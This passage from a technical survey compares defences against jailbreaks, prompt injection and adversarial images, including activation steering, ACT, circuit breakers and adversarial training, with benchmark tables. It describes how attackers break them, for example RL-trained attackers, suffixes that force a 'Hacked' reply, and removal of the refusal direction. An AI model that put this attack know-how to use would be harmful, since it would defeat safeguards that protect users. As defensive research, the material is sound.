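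The paper calls this activation steering, but the method copies a whole activation from a known paraphrase instead of using a steering vector. Some reduction in sensitivity to wording also follows from the method itself, because the later the activation is copied, the less computation remains in which the two phrasings can differ. The experiment supports the paper's explanation of why wording matters, but it gives no evidence that a fixed steering vector would make a model less sensitive to wording.

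### Tests that miss the damage

Developers often check a steering vector by testing the model's general knowledge before and after applying it. These tests contain few requests the model should refuse, so they can't show whether refusal has weakened. In the audit by Li and colleagues, steering Qwen2.5-14B changed its MMLU score by at most 3.2 points in the settings they checked. The attack success rate changed by an average of 20.6 points with the template that dictates the reply's opening.

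Some of the audit's knowledge scores could hardly have revealed a problem. Gemma-7B scored 22% on MMLU with and without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its score had little room to fall. Each of the four Qwen models kept exactly the same score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, in every setting, even though steering changed Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by up to 12.3 points. The steering may not have been active during the TriviaQA runs.

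Vision models allow a more direct measurement, because researchers can label which images contain a given concept. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, remove a concept from an image's final embedding by projecting out its direction. They then measure collateral damage, the loss of accuracy on images that never contained the concept:

collateral damage = accuracy before the edit − accuracy after it.

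One test uses CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "bald". A classifier predicts whether the face is male, and the edit removes one of the other 39 attributes. A perfect edit would leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. On embeddings from DINOv2, a widely used vision model, edits using directions computed as a difference in means changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average. Edits using directions from a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, changed it by only 0.02 points.

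This was hard to predict from detection scores. The average AUC for detecting an attribute was 0.83 for the difference in means and 0.88 for the support vector machine. The overlap between directions was a better indicator. Each difference-in-means direction had an average cosine of 0.82 with the most similar direction for another attribute, compared with 0.17 for the support vector machine. A difference in means captures everything that differs between the two groups. Bald people in photographs are mostly men, for example, so a baldness direction computed this way also contains information about sex, and removing that direction harms the classifier.

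The support vector machine's direction did the least collateral damage on faces, but it isn't always a better choice than the difference in means, which most of the refusal vectors described earlier use. Zaigrajew and colleagues also added watermarks that made a classifier mistake one kind of object for another, and tried to undo the effect using embeddings from another vision model, SigLIP. In two such tests, removing the difference-in-means direction recovered 89% and 81% of the lost accuracy, while removing the support vector machine's direction recovered 61% and 31%.

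## Training the correction into the weights

A developer can also use the correction as a training target. Instead of moving an attacked input's activations at run time, the developer adjusts the weights until the model produces the right activations without help. If h_θ(x) is the activation that a model with weights θ produces for input x, and θ₀ are the original weights, the simplest such loss is

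‖h_θ(attacked x) − h_θ₀(clean x)‖².

In the two-coordinate refusal example, a harmful request had the activation (4, 5) when asked plainly and (3, 1) as a jailbreak, so the loss starts at 1² + 4² = 17. Training lowers the loss by moving the jailbreak's activation towards (4, 5), where the model refuses. Unlike a fixed steering vector, training can keep the activation of the harmless yoga question unchanged, because the developer can include the question in the data with its current activation, (1, 1), as the target.

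### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Two earlier methods, both from 2024, also train on activations but do not match them to a clean input. Circuit breakers, from Zou and colleagues, push the activations for harmful material away from where they used to be. The developer trains a copy of the model to lower

max(0, cos(h_θ(x), h_θ₀(x)))

on harmful examples, while keeping the activations for ordinary examples close to the originals. Once the cosine reaches zero, the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, and the later layers should no longer be able to continue the harmful reply.

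Latent adversarial training, from Sheshadri and colleagues, is adversarial training with the attack moved inside the model. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an activation h instead of to the pixels:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ, y) ],

where y is the safe reply. Activations, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so PGD works well here. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replace the search for δ with a fixed attack. They argue that jailbreaks share one mechanism, which is to remove the refusal direction from the residual stream. They therefore delete that direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway.

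The adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues on circuit breakers succeeded every time, so training on activations is no guarantee of robustness either.

### Activation Consistency Training

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, May 2026) applies the matching loss to five open models that reason in writing before they answer. Irpan and colleagues introduced the method, ACT, in 2025 for models that mostly answer directly.

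Each training pair has a clean prompt and a wrapped one. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a harmful request and the wrapped prompt disguises that request. For injections, the clean prompt is a task with its data, and the wrapped prompt adds an instruction to the data. If the model treats both prompts alike, it refuses the disguised request and ignores the injected instruction.

A disguised request may share no words with the plain one, which leaves no obvious way to pair up their tokens. ACT compares only the tokens at the very end that are identical in both prompts. There are usually about six, all of them formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message, the start of the model's turn and the start of its reasoning. The loss is

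Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h_θ(wrapped)[ℓ, t] − h_θ₀(clean)[ℓ, t]‖²,

where ℓ runs over every layer and t over the shared tokens. These tokens have no content of their own, but attention carries information about the whole prompt into them just before the reply begins. Shah and colleagues add the same loss for ordinary prompts paired with themselves, which discourages unrelated changes. They compute the clean activations once, from the original model.

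The paper compares ACT with BCT, which trains on outputs. BCT trains the model to answer the wrapped prompt with the original model's full reply to the clean prompt, including its reasoning. ACT needs no replies, so its training does not take more compute when a model reasons at length. Both methods used the same 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 ordinary prompts for one defence, and the same 500 of each for the other.

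For the adaptive tests, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. The jailbreaking attacker had 40 attempts at each request and access to its earlier scores. The injecting attacker wrote eight suffixes per example, each meant to make the reply begin with "Hacked". An example counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of examples broken with no defence, with BCT and with ACT.

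| Model | Jailbreaks, fixed attacks | Jailbreaks, adaptive | Injections, adaptive | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 51.0 / 2.4 | 100 / 36 / 14 | 100 / 80.6 / 63.0 | 60.9 / 58.8 / 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 18.4 / 0.0 | 100 / 30 / 0 | 96.3 / 94.4 / 59.3 | 80.3 / 79.3 / 75.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 0.0 / 1.0 | 97 / 15.3 / 0 | 90.9 / 42.6 / 49.5 | 75.9 / 73.5 / 70.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2 / 0.0 / 4.5 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 100 / 57.4 / 37.0 | 83.1 / 80.7 / 75.2 |
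| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 14.3 / 11.2 | 88 / 57 / 33 | 100 / 98.1 / 96.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 / 66.9 |

In the models trained against jailbreaks, ACT lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points and BCT lowered them by 0.4 to 2.4, so ACT's better resistance to adaptive jailbreaks came with a larger loss of general knowledge.

ACT was much weaker against injections. On the two Qwen models and Gemma, it reduced the average success of fixed injections to 3.5% or less on each of three benchmarks. On the same models, the trained attacker succeeded on 59% to 96% of examples, with eight attempts at each. That makes the test harder than a single fixed injection, but the gap is too wide for the extra attempts to explain all of it.

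Even the adaptive jailbreak figures may be too favourable to the defences. On Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, fixed attacks succeeded 51% of the time, but the trained attacker succeeded on only 36% of requests despite having 40 attempts at each, so it must have missed attacks that were already known. Shah and colleagues also ran no attack that uses the defended model's gradients.

On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections succeeded between 21% and 57% of the time against a version of SecAlign trained for the comparison, and under 3% of the time against ACT. But that version was trained on 500 pairs, whereas Russinovich used 8,640 on gpt-oss-20b and got a much stronger defence, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well SecAlign can work.

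### What the training changes

One experiment helps explain ACT's advantage on jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues took the reasoning that had led undefended models to answer jailbreaks, substituted it for a defended model's own reasoning, and let the defended model write only the final answer. The ACT models refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models followed the reasoning and complied. ACT acts on the tokens just before the reasoning starts, so its effect does not depend on what the model writes next. On Qwen3-8B, the ACT model refused all 82 prompts even when the first sentence of a compliant answer was already in place.

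In some models, adding a steering vector may reproduce much of what ACT does. For the Qwen3-8B steering test described earlier, Shah and colleagues computed the direction by averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared tokens. At the highest steering strength, adding this direction made the original model refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it made the trained model comply with most of them. The smaller Qwen model behaved similarly, but the effect was only partial in the other three models. An operator would still have to train a model with ACT first to find this particular direction.

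### Steering trained on simulated jailbreaks

*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains the steering rule against an attacker, to stop jailbreaks unlike any the defender has collected. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, when AlphaSteer was fitted to only some kinds of jailbreak on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, attack scores were between 1.8 and 8.4 for those kinds and above 30 for the others.

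The method trains a small network f that assigns a number to each activation, high for requests that the model refuses and lower for everything else. The gradient of f points towards refusal, so the defender moves the activation a few steps along it:

h ← h + η∇f(h).

Training uses no real jailbreak prompts and alternates between two stages. The attacker's stage starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and searches for directions that move them to where f corrects them least. The defender's stage then adjusts f so that its gradient is large at these simulated jailbreaks and close to zero at harmless activations. These stages correspond to the inner and outer loops of adversarial training, except that the attacker perturbs activations instead of pixels and the defender updates the steering rule instead of the model's weights.

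Each cell in the next table gives two figures reported by Papernotes. The first is a harmfulness score for replies under six kinds of attack, so lower is better. The second is the average score on three ability tests minus the percentage of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 / 56.5 | 59.7 / 56.4 | 33.3 / 74.8 |
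| Circuit breakers | 3.9 / 14.0 | 5.4 / −26.0 | 5.7 / 40.3 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.1 / 23.5 | 6.7 / 24.5 | 5.8 / 46.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 5.4 / 37.9 | 5.9 / 31.4 | 4.5 / 49.8 |
| *Steering Beyond the Support* | 4.0 / 46.5 | 5.3 / 36.6 | 4.5 / 53.5 |

All four defences stop most of these attacks, and they differ mainly in how useful they leave the model. Circuit breakers are the least useful because the Mistral model refused 83% of the harmless requests with them. The new method does best, though it still scores 10 to 21 points lower than no defence. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced the new method, and it may not have used the best settings for the other three.

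They also tested attackers who knew the defence. On the Mistral model, a suffix search against the defended model raised the harm score from 7.1 to 12.6. The score reached 15.5 when the search also looked for activations where the gradient of f is small, to keep the dose low. Without a defence, the score was 63.3. The second attack's limited success is encouraging, although suffix search is an unreliable attack on language models.

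### A3: a trained module for image classifiers

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, combine a run-time edit with full adversarial training. Their module, A3, sits near the end of an image classifier and rescales its channels, the grids of activations that a convolutional layer produces. A small learned layer computes a mask that selects some of the channels. If s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ the total in the selected channels, the module computes

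f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁),

then multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the rest by f. With s₁ = 999 and s₂ = 99, f is 2/3, so the selected channels shrink to a third of their size and the others to two thirds.

During training, the module also produces an amplified copy of the activations, with the selected channels multiplied by 1 + f and the rest by 2 − f. One added loss penalises the network when an attacked image's shrunken activations produce a worse prediction than the amplified ones. Another pulls the class scores for the attacked image towards those for the clean image and away from those produced by the amplified copy.

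On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 to 3.4 points across two networks and three kinds of adversarial training. The gain looks much larger under PGD. The module added 0.4% to the computation of the smaller network, a ResNet-18, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points with standard adversarial training. Gonçalves and colleagues also switched the module off after training, which separates the effect of the edit from that of training with it.

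| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 20 steps of PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 49.1 | 44.3 |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.6 | 46.7 |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.7 | 47.3 |

Under AutoAttack, 2.4 points of the 3-point gain come from the rest of the network and 0.6 from the run-time edit. Under PGD, the edit seems to add 7.1 points, but probably mostly because PGD misses perturbations that AutoAttack finds. Gonçalves and colleagues had used a smooth mask to try to avoid obfuscated gradients. An earlier defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations at each layer, and its accuracy on RobustBench fell from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% under a stronger attack.

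### Adversarial training at its best

A fair comparison should use the strongest adversarially trained models. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. The model that Mądry and colleagues published with their original method has 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% clean accuracy on the same list.

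The leader's clean accuracy is only about one percentage point below the 94.78% of the ordinary network on the list, but that network is much smaller and was trained without the extra images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds that adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy substantially.

On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the best model that RobustBench distributes is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a larger training run, on web-scale data, that beat the earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 points. If that record was close to 60%, as the RobustBench list suggests, the new model reached about 71%.

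RobustBench also lists a corrected score for MeanSparse, the edit that Amini and colleagues added to the leading CIFAR-10 model. An attack that approximates the gradient of MeanSparse reduces the edited model's score from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below the score without the edit. On another leading model, MeanSparse raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the same attack reduced it to 68.94%. MeanSparse therefore adds no robustness to either model against an attacker who accounts for it.

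### Paying once or paying per query

Adversarial training does most of its computation before deployment, whereas a run-time edit adds computation to every input. If training takes T seconds of computing and the edit adds Δt seconds per input, both will have used the same amount of computing time after T/Δt inputs.

By the timings that Su and Balogh give, ATAC adds 14.8 milliseconds per image. Suppose that adversarial fine-tuning would take 100 hours on the same kind of graphics card. The break-even point is then

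100 × 3,600 s / 0.0148 s ≈ 24 million images.

A service that handles a million images a day would reach the break-even point in under a month, and one that handles 10,000 a day would take more than six years. The break-even point depends heavily on the edit. R-TPT adds about 0.9 seconds per image and would break even after some 400,000 images. Robust Feature Inference adds only about a microsecond per image and would need more than 300 billion images.

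The accuracy a model loses in fine-tuning can matter more than the computing required, because the training is done once but the lower accuracy affects users for as long as the model is in service. On Su and Balogh's six datasets, ATAC's accuracy on unaltered images was 13.5 points higher than that of FARE, the fine-tuned model that lost the least. At that rate, FARE would make about 3.2 million more mistakes than ATAC over 24 million unaltered images.

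The 100 hours are an assumption, and the compute needed for training varies enormously. According to Kulkarni and Weng, TRADES takes 150 to 200 times as much compute as standard training. A ten-step attack multiplies the work in each training step by only about eleven, so other choices, such as training for longer, presumably account for much of the increase. Faster versions are less robust, and three on RobustBench score between 43% and 45%. A developer who needs an ordinary image classifier can also download a robust one instead of training one, as Kulkarni and Weng did before adding their masks.

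### Attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training protects much less against perturbations larger than those used in training. For example, the CLIP models fine-tuned with a budget of 1/255 lost most of their robust accuracy at 4/255.

A model trained against one kind of change may also fail against another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing every one of them by 8 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8√3,072, or about 443. Changing just three values from 0 to 255 gives a length of 255√3, or about 442. The second perturbation is slightly shorter, but training at 8/255 never includes such a change, because no single value can move by more than 8. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested models trained with a per-pixel limit against attacks that limit the perturbation's Euclidean length or the sum of the absolute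 changes. They found that robustness to these unseen attacks improved when the network began with a few convolutional layers instead of cutting the image directly into patches.

Simulated attacks don't cover every real attack either. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates jailbreaks by moving the activations of refused requests in straight lines, and its developers acknowledge that this may not reach the activations of requests written in base64 or a cipher. Either kind of defence has to be fitted again to cover a new attack. For a steering vector, this can take less than a minute, as it did for Jailbreak Antidote.
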